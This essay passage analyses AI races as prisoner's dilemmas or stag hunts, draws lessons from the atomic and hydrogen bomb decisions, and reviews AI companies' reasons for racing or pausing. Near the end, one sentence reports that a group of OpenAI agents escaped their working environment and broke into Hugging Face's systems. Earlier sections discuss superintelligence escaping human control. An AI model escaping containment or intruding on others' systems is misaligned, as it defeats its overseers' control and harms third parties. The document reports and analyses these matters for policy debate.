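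They then suppose that a firm may face a rival that will never stop. In one illustration, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profit, racing for ever is worth 1.2 times, and stopping when the rival never stops is worth 0.7 times. By their formulas, if news of a stop takes two periods to arrive on average, the firms always race when each thinks the chance that its rival is sensible is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria. Above 17%, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium. The game is again a stag hunt, but the firms need only a little trust to stop because they have so much to gain from it.

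More transparency doesn't always help. At some levels of trust, faster news of whether a rival has stopped gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first, and the agreement to stop together fails. If the news arrives faster still, it helps again. This qualifies the warning by Armstrong and colleagues about information on rivals' capabilities, because news that a rival has stopped can be valuable even where news of its progress is harmful.

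*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again. It assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium is to race. If it is moderate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria, and if it is high, only keeping pace is. Firms can keep pace in equilibrium even if they care only about their own profits and no government steps in. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead.

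### Whether racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They borrow their premises from people who want the United States to race: that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They derive three dangers from these premises.

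The first is war, because a country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres before the project is finished. If it can steal the research, it has less need to attack, but then the leader loses its lead. The trailing country might also hold off if it thought it could win, but the race would then be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

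The second danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power would also threaten the survival of the country that built it, if that country could not control it. A decisive lead requires very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. The last danger is that the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

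To illustrate the game, Katzke and Futerman give each government a payoff of 10 if both hold and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding is then better if 10*p* is more than 1 + *p*, where *p* is the chance that the rival holds, so a government does better to hold if that chance is more than about 11%. In another of their examples, the United States races despite fearing disaster. It thinks its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, but that if it abstains there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. If it put China's chance at 5% instead, it would hold.

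Their comparison with the Manhattan Project is imperfect in one respect, because a superintelligence that nobody controlled would endanger everyone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, describes a nuclear arms race in which a bomb endangers only the other side. The bomb costs 1 to build and lets its owner take 2 from an unarmed rival, so building is better whatever the rival does.

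One reply is that governments care more about their position relative to rivals than about absolute safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone loses, and the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The formula has no term for disaster, which makes it a weak guide to what countries ought to do, but it is more convincing as a description of how leaders think. Leaders may see defeat by a rival as immediate and losing control of AI as remote, and if they do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma even if the technology would kill them.

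Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI development although both acknowledge that AI could be catastrophic. It models the race as a contest to act first. A shared catastrophe may deter neither country, because one that expects its rival to go ahead faces much the same danger even if it stays out. This is a serious objection to the view that fear alone will stop a race, but it depends on each country expecting the other to go ahead.

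Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a disaster would have to be. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and measure the cost of catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

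- If catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what winning is worth, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each country should pause even if the other races.

If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one country is well ahead, the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the world is moving towards a pause because experts, voters and governments have become more worried since 2023. But declarations and opinion polls are poor evidence of how a president would weigh extinction against defeat. Two of the seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

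Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because civilian and military systems are too much alike. They rely instead on superintelligence requiring a separate, recognisable project. I think this leaves them open to their most difficult objection, that there may be no such project to forgo if companies reach superintelligence by improving ordinary products a little at a time.

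### What verification changes

In the first worked game, racing alone was attractive because it paid 5. Suppose now that inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a secret project early enough for the other country to respond by racing too. The cheat then gets 1 if caught and 5 if not:

5(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 5 − 4*d*

Once *d* is above one quarter, racing alone yields less than the 4 each country gets when both hold, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. When *d* is one half, racing alone yields 3, as in the second game. Detection also protects a country that holds alone, because half the time it can respond and get 1 instead of 0. Its average payoff rises to 0.5, and holding is now the better choice if there is just over a one in three chance that the other country will hold.

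Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does a similar calculation for a pause in AI development and finds that a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter secret projects, even though most of them would still succeed if started. It also remains an equilibrium for all sides to race, so inspections make restraint possible but don't guarantee it.

Gan also shows why such an agreement might not last. Both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so a secret project can catch up faster. In his example, a follower would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later. Inspectors have to work faster as the pause goes on, which costs more, and after about 19 months the agreement is no longer worth the expense. The agreement could last nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but neither country would sign if monitoring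 cost twice as much.

Whether inspectors could do this depends on what they can see. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check on them:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
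- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. The first three could be much more precise, but cheats could probably get around them until engineers have done a lot more research.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could control the chips they know about, if necessary by cutting the power. Inspectors could also track new chips, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three make the high-bandwidth memory. Finding hidden chips is harder. A hundred of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips fit in a 12-metre container, but a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment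 that satellites can spot. One automated classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one.

Those results apply only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the builders deliberately conceal them. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, so a site too small to matter today may matter later. On this evidence, an agreement to stop the largest training runs looks much more feasible than a permanent ban on a capability that could eventually be trained on a small cluster.

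### Where the payoffs come from

Changing one payoff from 5 to 3 reversed the recommendation in the worked games, and nobody has measured that payoff for AI. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn readers to look only at the order of the payoffs in their tables, but the two sides dispute that order. A model can show that a conclusion follows from certain preferences, but evidence that the Chinese or American government has those preferences must come from outside the model.

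Most of these models also assume that there are two players and that each has a single set of goals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, though few of them could have competed with the leaders. Within a country, a president who faces an election in two years may have goals that differ from the country's interests over twenty years.

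The payoffs can also change during the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. In a stag hunt, this is enough to make a country's mistaken fear that its opponents will race come true.

Builders' statements about their own preferences are some evidence of which game they are in. Fudenberg and Koh report that at Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so", and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well. If they meant it, their companies are in something like a stag hunt. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to give the same answer and then race.

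## What the builders of the atomic and hydrogen bombs said and knew

Historians can sometimes tell from the archives whether a country was right to fear its rival, which game theorists can't work out from a payoff table. The people who built the first nuclear weapons left letters, minutes and sworn testimony about what they thought their rivals were doing, and much of what the rivals were actually doing has since become known.

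### The fear of a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, drafted most of it. The letter, reprinted by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), calls such bombs conceivable but "much less certain" than the chain reaction. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the two men also wanted Roosevelt to know that the United States lacked good uranium ore, to appoint someone to deal with the physicists, and to help fund their research.

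Einstein (1939) ended his letter with thin evidence about Germany. He wrote that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over, perhaps because a senior German official's son worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments. But there was good reason to worry. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only eight months earlier, and the German army started a uranium project that autumn.

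The German project never became a serious attempt to build a bomb. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that in June 1942 German physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Hitler decided against an all-out effort, and the physicists continued small experiments on reactors.

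That same month Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. Compton assumed that German scientists were as able as his own and would reach the same conclusion. He was right that they understood the physics, but they thought a bomb would be much harder to build than he did, and that the Americans were also very unlikely to succeed.

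Two countries with similar knowledge therefore made opposite decisions in the same summer, partly because the Americans thought they were in a race and the Germans did not. Players in a stag hunt can likewise choose differently because they expect different things of each other. Another reason was that Germany needed the men and materials for other weapons.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. Agents could all too easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and they saw no sign of factories on the necessary scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not rely on this conclusion. He wrote in January 1944 that the Allies first had to explain away the German scientists' early interest and the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

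His caution is understandable, because if he was wrong, Hitler might be the only leader with an atomic bomb. But by his standard the Allies could relax only after proving that Germany had no bomb project, which they couldn't do until their soldiers had occupied the country. The same standard could justify building a weapon against almost any secretive rival.

Other officials were already describing the race differently. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". In June he used the past tense, telling some of the same people that it had been in a serious race.

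In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit examined captured papers in Strasbourg. He was the scientific head of Alsos, an Allied mission that followed the advancing armies to find out what German scientists had done. Years later he called the papers "irrefutable" proof that Germany had no atomic weapons, in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. According to Wellerstein, he was less sure at the time and wanted the confirmation that came the following spring. Even so, eight months before they tested their first bomb, the Americans had strong evidence that Germany had none.

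### Why the work went on

The Americans worked faster after Germany surrendered. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, told a government hearing in 1954 that he did not think they had ever worked harder than between the German surrender and the bombing of Japan. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the hearing transcript edited by the historian Richard Polenberg (2002), also records that Oppenheimer suggested design changes that would have used the scarce nuclear material more efficiently. Groves refused because the changes would have caused a delay. Both men wanted a bomb before the war with Japan ended.

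By then the bomb had become a weapon to use against a country that had no bomb and no serious prospect of one. Wellerstein thinks this helps explain why Szilard, who had done much to start the project, came to oppose it. The project's purpose had changed more than Szilard's views had. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender.

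Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left the Manhattan Project. In a passage from his 1985 essay that Miller (2005) quotes in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, Rotblat explained that he had joined because he thought only the ability to retaliate would stop Germany from using a bomb. He had never imagined that the Allies would use theirs. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same essay, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. He stayed for a while because, as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had given up, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

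Security officers, who had wrongly suspected Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviets, made him promise not to tell his colleagues at Los Alamos why he was leaving. He let them think he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, so his departure could not start a discussion there about whether others should leave too. He wrote his account forty years later, and Wellerstein points to a biography that discusses other reasons he may have had for leaving.

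Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had joined because of Germany did not leave too. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

These reasons do not include "someone else would build it", which by then would have been a poor reason for the Allies as a whole. Germany had stopped trying, Japan's research was tiny and the Soviet programme was still small, so no other country was in a position to take over from the United States and Britain. Almost every scientist at Los Alamos could be replaced, however, and the laboratory finished the bomb without Rotblat.

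The Allies' work on the bomb also helped turn the Soviet Union into a competitor. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, spies obtained a British government report which concluded that a bomb was feasible. The report and news of German research led Stalin to consider resuming nuclear work in 1942, and he went ahead even though the Germans were advancing through his country. He ordered an all-out effort only after Hiroshima. Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, but they also learned that a bomb would work, which they didn't need spies to find out.

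Oppenheimer offered a different explanation of why the scientists had built the bomb. In a speech at Los Alamos on 2 November 1945, which the laboratory has republished as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), he listed fear of the enemy, which "wore off a little", along with curiosity and a sense of adventure. He also gave a version of the participation argument, saying that the bomb was more likely to lead to a reasonable outcome if the United States developed it than if anyone else did. Then he set these reasons aside and called the work "an organic necessity". A scientist "cannot stop such a thing", he said, because scientists believe that it is good to find out how the world works and to give humanity as much power over it as possible.

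Oppenheimer's explanation doesn't account for Rotblat, a scientist who stopped working on the bomb. It also fits badly with another part of the same speech, where Oppenheimer said that the project had involved no revolutionary ideas and that he didn't feel its scientists had learned very much from it "in a deep sense". If so, the wish to understand the world can't be the main reason for an effort that employed well over a hundred thousand people, most of whom were building and running factories. The necessity he described was closer to a set of values that his colleagues shared. Bimber would have called his explanation a norm-based theory.

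### The hydrogen bomb debate

When the Americans considered building a hydrogen bomb, they had a real rival in the Soviet Union, which tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. A hydrogen bomb, which Americans called the "Super", would use an atomic bomb to start nuclear fusion in a form of hydrogen, and could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had been promoting the idea since 1942. Hans Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos, testified that Teller would not do his share of the agreed wartime work and had to be allowed to pursue his own ideas. In October 1949 Teller and several allies lobbied for an urgent programme. His allies included Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons.

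The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer. On 30 October the committee reported that a determined effort had a "better than even chance" of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort, and all hoped the world could avoid such bombs. They did want more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

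They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted it to renounce the Super unconditionally. They thought the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and hoped that other countries would follow the American example. They answered the argument that the Russians might build one anyway by saying that an American programme would not deter them. They added that if the Soviet Union used a Super, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

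This reply does not depend on the Soviets holding back. In the games worked through in the previous section, a country that held back while its rival raced got the worst payoff. The majority argued that this outcome would not be so bad for the United States, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, thought it would be "intolerable".

The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but made a conditional proposal that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that Americans would very probably detect any test even without inspectors, and that the American stock of atomic bombs would provide a way to respond to cheating.

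The five commissioners split three to two against the programme. In their memorandum to Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they conceded that they could not settle the question themselves. On 31 January 1950 three senior officials met the president for seven minutes. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982. In his account, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice". Truman announced that day that he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

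Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and from the answer he concluded both that they would and that he should. Forecasters of nuclear proliferation later made the first of these mistakes when they assumed that Sweden and Canada would build nuclear weapons because they could. The officials meeting with Truman, however, had good reason to expect the Soviet Union to try.

### What the Soviet Union was doing

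The Soviet Union was already trying to build a hydrogen bomb. In June 1948, the physicist Andrei Sakharov's teacher, Igor Tamm, received orders to help study whether one was feasible, according to the American Institute of Physics' account of Sakharov's early career, *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. That was more than a year before the first Soviet atomic test and 19 months before Truman's decision. In *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), the Russian weapons scientist German Goncharov writes that spies helped the early work but that Soviet scientists developed many important ideas independently. Bundy found no sign that the Soviet government ever hesitated.

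This is much better evidence for the inevitability argument than the German case. The Joint Chiefs told Truman that a unilateral American decision not to build the weapon would not stop others from developing it, and they were probably right. Oppenheimer came to agree, testifying in 1954 that it had probably been "wholly beyond our power" to prevent the Russians from somehow getting ahead with it, though he still thought the world would be safer if neither side had built one.

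Whether the United States had to hurry is a separate question. In January 1950 neither side had a design that worked. Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1950 to 1953, testified that the American design of 1949 would probably never have worked. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in early 1951, and the Americans tested it in November 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb nine months later. According to *The Soviet Response*, it was small enough for an aircraft to drop, unlike the American device, but its yield was only 400 kilotons and its design limited how powerful it could be. The Soviets did not test a bomb comparable to the American design until November 1955.

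The Soviet Union was either nine months or three years behind the United States, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Nobody knows how long the Soviet Union would have taken without an American test to follow. Some physicists have suspected that Soviet scientists learned the crucial idea by analysing fallout from the 1952 American explosion, but Soviet veterans said that they failed to collect usable samples.

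Strauss believed that the United States had decided barely in time. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, disagreed. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he judged the Oppenheimer committee's advice basically correct, and elsewhere he argued that the Americans could have waited for the first Soviet test, in August 1953, and still had time. The dates support him, since the Americans took 33 months from Truman's decision to their own test. Had they started after the Soviet test and taken as long, they would have finished in May 1956, about six months after the Soviets tested a comparable weapon, and they would have had far more atomic bombs than the Soviets throughout.

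Bundy accepted York's technical case but not his political one. He thought no president could have renounced the weapon unilaterally and then politically survived the news of a Soviet breakthrough. On this view Truman had little choice, and American voters and senators constrained him more than physics did.

### What Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet"

Oppenheimer's best-known remark about building weapons comes from his 1954 security hearing, which the government held partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", he said, and people argue about what to do with it only afterwards. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb. But he was explaining why the committee would have written a different report in 1949 if it had known about the design Teller and Ulam found later.

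Dean's testimony supports this as a description of how the scientists behaved. In June 1951 the leading weapons scientists spent two days in Princeton discussing the new design, with Oppenheimer presiding. Dean recalled that everyone left enthusiastic and that "the bickering was gone". Four days later Dean committed the commission to a new plant. Oppenheimer said his committee never raised the moral and political questions again.

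One explanation is that a clever solution delighted them. Another is that a workable design made Soviet success more likely, which weakened the case for restraint. Oppenheimer also gave this reason, saying that if the committee had known of a workable design in 1949, it would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon out of enemy hands. Under either explanation, Fermi and Rabi's objection that the weapon was evil still applied, since the new design made it easier to build but no less destructive.

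Oppenheimer also had a reason to play down his earlier opposition, because it was one of the charges against him. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* quotes him as saying that the committee's opposition had not been "unqualified and permanent". When the government's lawyer reminded him that he had signed a statement that a super bomb "should never be produced", Oppenheimer admitted that the statement opposed the whole programme, not only a rushed one. Conant had written the statement, but Oppenheimer's signature in 1949 is better evidence of what he thought then than his testimony under cross-examination five years later.

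### Whether a test ban was possible

Bundy's main complaint was that Truman heard only two options, building the hydrogen bomb or renouncing it unilaterally. Fermi and Rabi's pledge could have become a third, which Bundy called a thermonuclear test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union could have continued their calculations but agreed not to explode a hydrogen bomb. Nobody could be sure of having a working weapon without testing it. American aircraft had just detected a Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust far from the site, so the agreement would not have needed inspectors on Soviet soil, whom Stalin would not have accepted.

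In the previous section's terms, this was a coordinated pause with a high chance of detecting the most important form of cheating. But Bundy found no evidence that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further or studied it for Truman. Secrecy limited the debate to a handful of people, and the committee's members obeyed the rules and did not lobby. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, privately urged Secretary of State Dean Acheson to consider that the first test would end the last chance of a ban. By then the test had too much money and political support behind it for Acheson to try to stop it.

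One serious doubt about the plan is that negotiators would have had to decide how much fusion to allow in a bomb. The General Advisory Committee itself strongly favoured "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion to make fission more efficient, and wanted to test one in 1951. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb got most of its energy from fission. Permitted tests could also have taught both sides something about the forbidden weapon.

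The other is Stalin. EncycloSearch quotes Sakharov's later view that Soviet leaders would have taken any American renunciation as a trick or stupidity, and exploited it. His view counts heavily against the majority's hope of leading by example, but less against a mutual ban, because he was describing the United States holding back alone. He was also a young physicist in 1949, with no part in Stalin's decisions. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban. In 1963, ten years after Stalin's death, the two governments did sign a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but by then both had large hydrogen bombs.

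Historians with the same documents still disagree about the lost opportunity because they are guessing how the Soviet Union would have answered an offer that nobody made. The United States would have lost little by making one in 1950, and the answer would have shown whether the Soviet Union was willing to stop.

### Bombers and missiles

American officials later overestimated the Soviet Union twice in the 1950s. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, foreign observers counted more long-range bombers than they expected, apparently because the same aircraft flew past more than once. American intelligence forecast a fleet of several hundred within a few years, and in 1956 Congress voted about $900 million extra, mainly for bombers. U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union that summer, and their photographs showed far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied.

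After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many American experts believed that it was also far ahead in intercontinental missiles, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Belfield and Ruhl cite Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, who recalled that a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, while the United States had about forty. The American army and navy had doubted the higher estimates, but officials had sidelined their views.

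The United States kept building after learning this, as it had after learning that there was no German bomb, and by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Belfield and Ruhl say the American effort hastened the arrival of intercontinental missiles. The effort certainly increased their number, but the Soviet Union had flown the first one in August 1957, so they would have arrived in some form anyway.

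The Soviet build-up of the 1960s may not have been simply a response to the American one. War on the Rocks cautions against assuming that each side simply reacted to the other, and points to three Cold War studies prompted by concern that this assumption had led to bad American policy. Armies and design bureaus also had their own reasons for wanting more missiles.

Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists of 1942 were right to press for a bomb, given how little they knew, and they want better intelligence rather than complacency. They don't claim that every race is imaginary, and because they chose cases in which the fears were mistaken, their cases can't show how often such fears are. Officials have also underestimated rivals. American intelligence expected the first Soviet atomic bomb four years later than it came. But a few cases are enough to refute the claim that experts inside a government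 can be trusted to know when they are in a race. Compton, Stimson and the missile analysts were able and had access to secrets, yet all of them believed in a lead or a race that did not exist.

Belfield and Ruhl thought such mistakes were especially likely with AI, because outsiders find it hard to verify what software can do. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warned that a country could fake progress and draw others into spending heavily to match it. They also reassured American readers in 2022 that the United States and its allies dominated in advanced chips, top research and talent. Four years later the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, so anyone who had taken the reassurance as a forecast would have underestimated China.

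## How AI companies and governments have used the argument

Historians waited decades to read the minutes of the hydrogen bomb debate, but AI company leaders have already published many of their reasons for building AI. A lawsuit has made public others that they wrote in private.

### Reasons for starting a laboratory

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December. The email became public after Musk sued the company.

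Altman was making the participation argument, but he gave no reason for thinking that AI was unstoppable. He had better grounds for expecting Google to be first, since it had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in 2014. But he did not ask whether a second laboratory would make Google move faster. Google later developed a capable chatbot but kept it from the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google released a competitor within four months, and it might well have waited longer without OpenAI.

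In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried about a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise fits Altman's reasoning, because people who build a technology only to keep it from careless rivals have no reason to continue once someone careful is ahead. But the founders of AI companies have seldom judged each other careful enough. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause for six months. That July he launched his own company, xAI, saying he would pause AI if he could but that this did not seem realistic.

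Anthropic has described its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains more fully why he and his colleagues started the company. He says the risk depends on the choices of builders and governments, and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that a careful company could publish safety methods for others to copy. It could also attract talented people, and rivals would have to behave better to win them back. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

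Amodei claims that the world faces less risk with Anthropic than without it. He concedes that although a company has most influence on its rivals when it leads them, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether the added care has reduced risk more than the added speed has increased it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, used a more modest version of the argument. When he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". This was an excuse in Austin's sense, since Hinton didn't claim that the result was good. He used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" problems when asked about his work, but he had stopped.

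The history supports Hinton's factual claim fairly well. Paul Werbos described a way to train neural networks in 1974, twelve years before Hinton and two colleagues published the paper that made the method famous. A Swiss group won image-recognition contests with neural networks running on graphics chips in 2011, a year before Hinton and two of his students won the contest that convinced the rest of the field.

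### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that promised to pause the training of more capable models if it could not meet the safety standards it had set for them. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that omitted this promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe. It said the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

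The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Time, the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

This reasoning can hold even if AI isn't inevitable, but only if rivals would continue and are much less careful. The short lags between the leading companies suggest that rivals would soon replace a company that dropped out. But in the simplest model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race becomes safer when one of three identical teams drops out. A team's departure would make things worse only if that team was much more careful than the teams that remained.

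Withdrawing the promise may also have affected Anthropic's rivals. In a stag hunt, a published commitment to stop gives the other players a reason to hold back too. But an unconditional promise might have tempted competitors to wait for Anthropic to stop and then overtake it. A promise to pause if the others did too would have avoided that problem and is closer to what the company now recommends for the industry.

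### "Fundamentally untenable"

A month before the policy changed, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe is so simple that AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". If one company did not build it, he wrote, others would do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement.

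The remark about the transistor contains no date, so it is not an argument against slowing down. His point about other companies is a replaceability claim, which is plausible if only one company withdraws. Only his point about authoritarian countries counts against a slowdown by all the democracies, and that point is a forecast of what the Chinese government would choose.

Earlier in the essay, Amodei calls the idea that AI will inevitably destroy humanity "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI could also be self-fulfilling, but he doesn't make that point.

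He did allow for "a slight moderation" if the United States and its allies denied China advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would set China back by a few years, he argued, and the democracies could use that lead to build AI more carefully. He complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures, and blamed the trillions of dollars at stake.

### Calls for a slowdown

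In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace such research, but did not say when these should be used.

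Soon afterwards a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

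Much of the essay nevertheless reads like technological determinism. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and treats new algorithms largely as discoveries researchers make on the way to bigger computers. He calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, "a natural conclusion of sustained technological progress". OpenAI is working towards it because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. But he then says that recursive self-improvement is only where the current path leads, and that people must make "a conscious choice" about whether to follow that path. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human.

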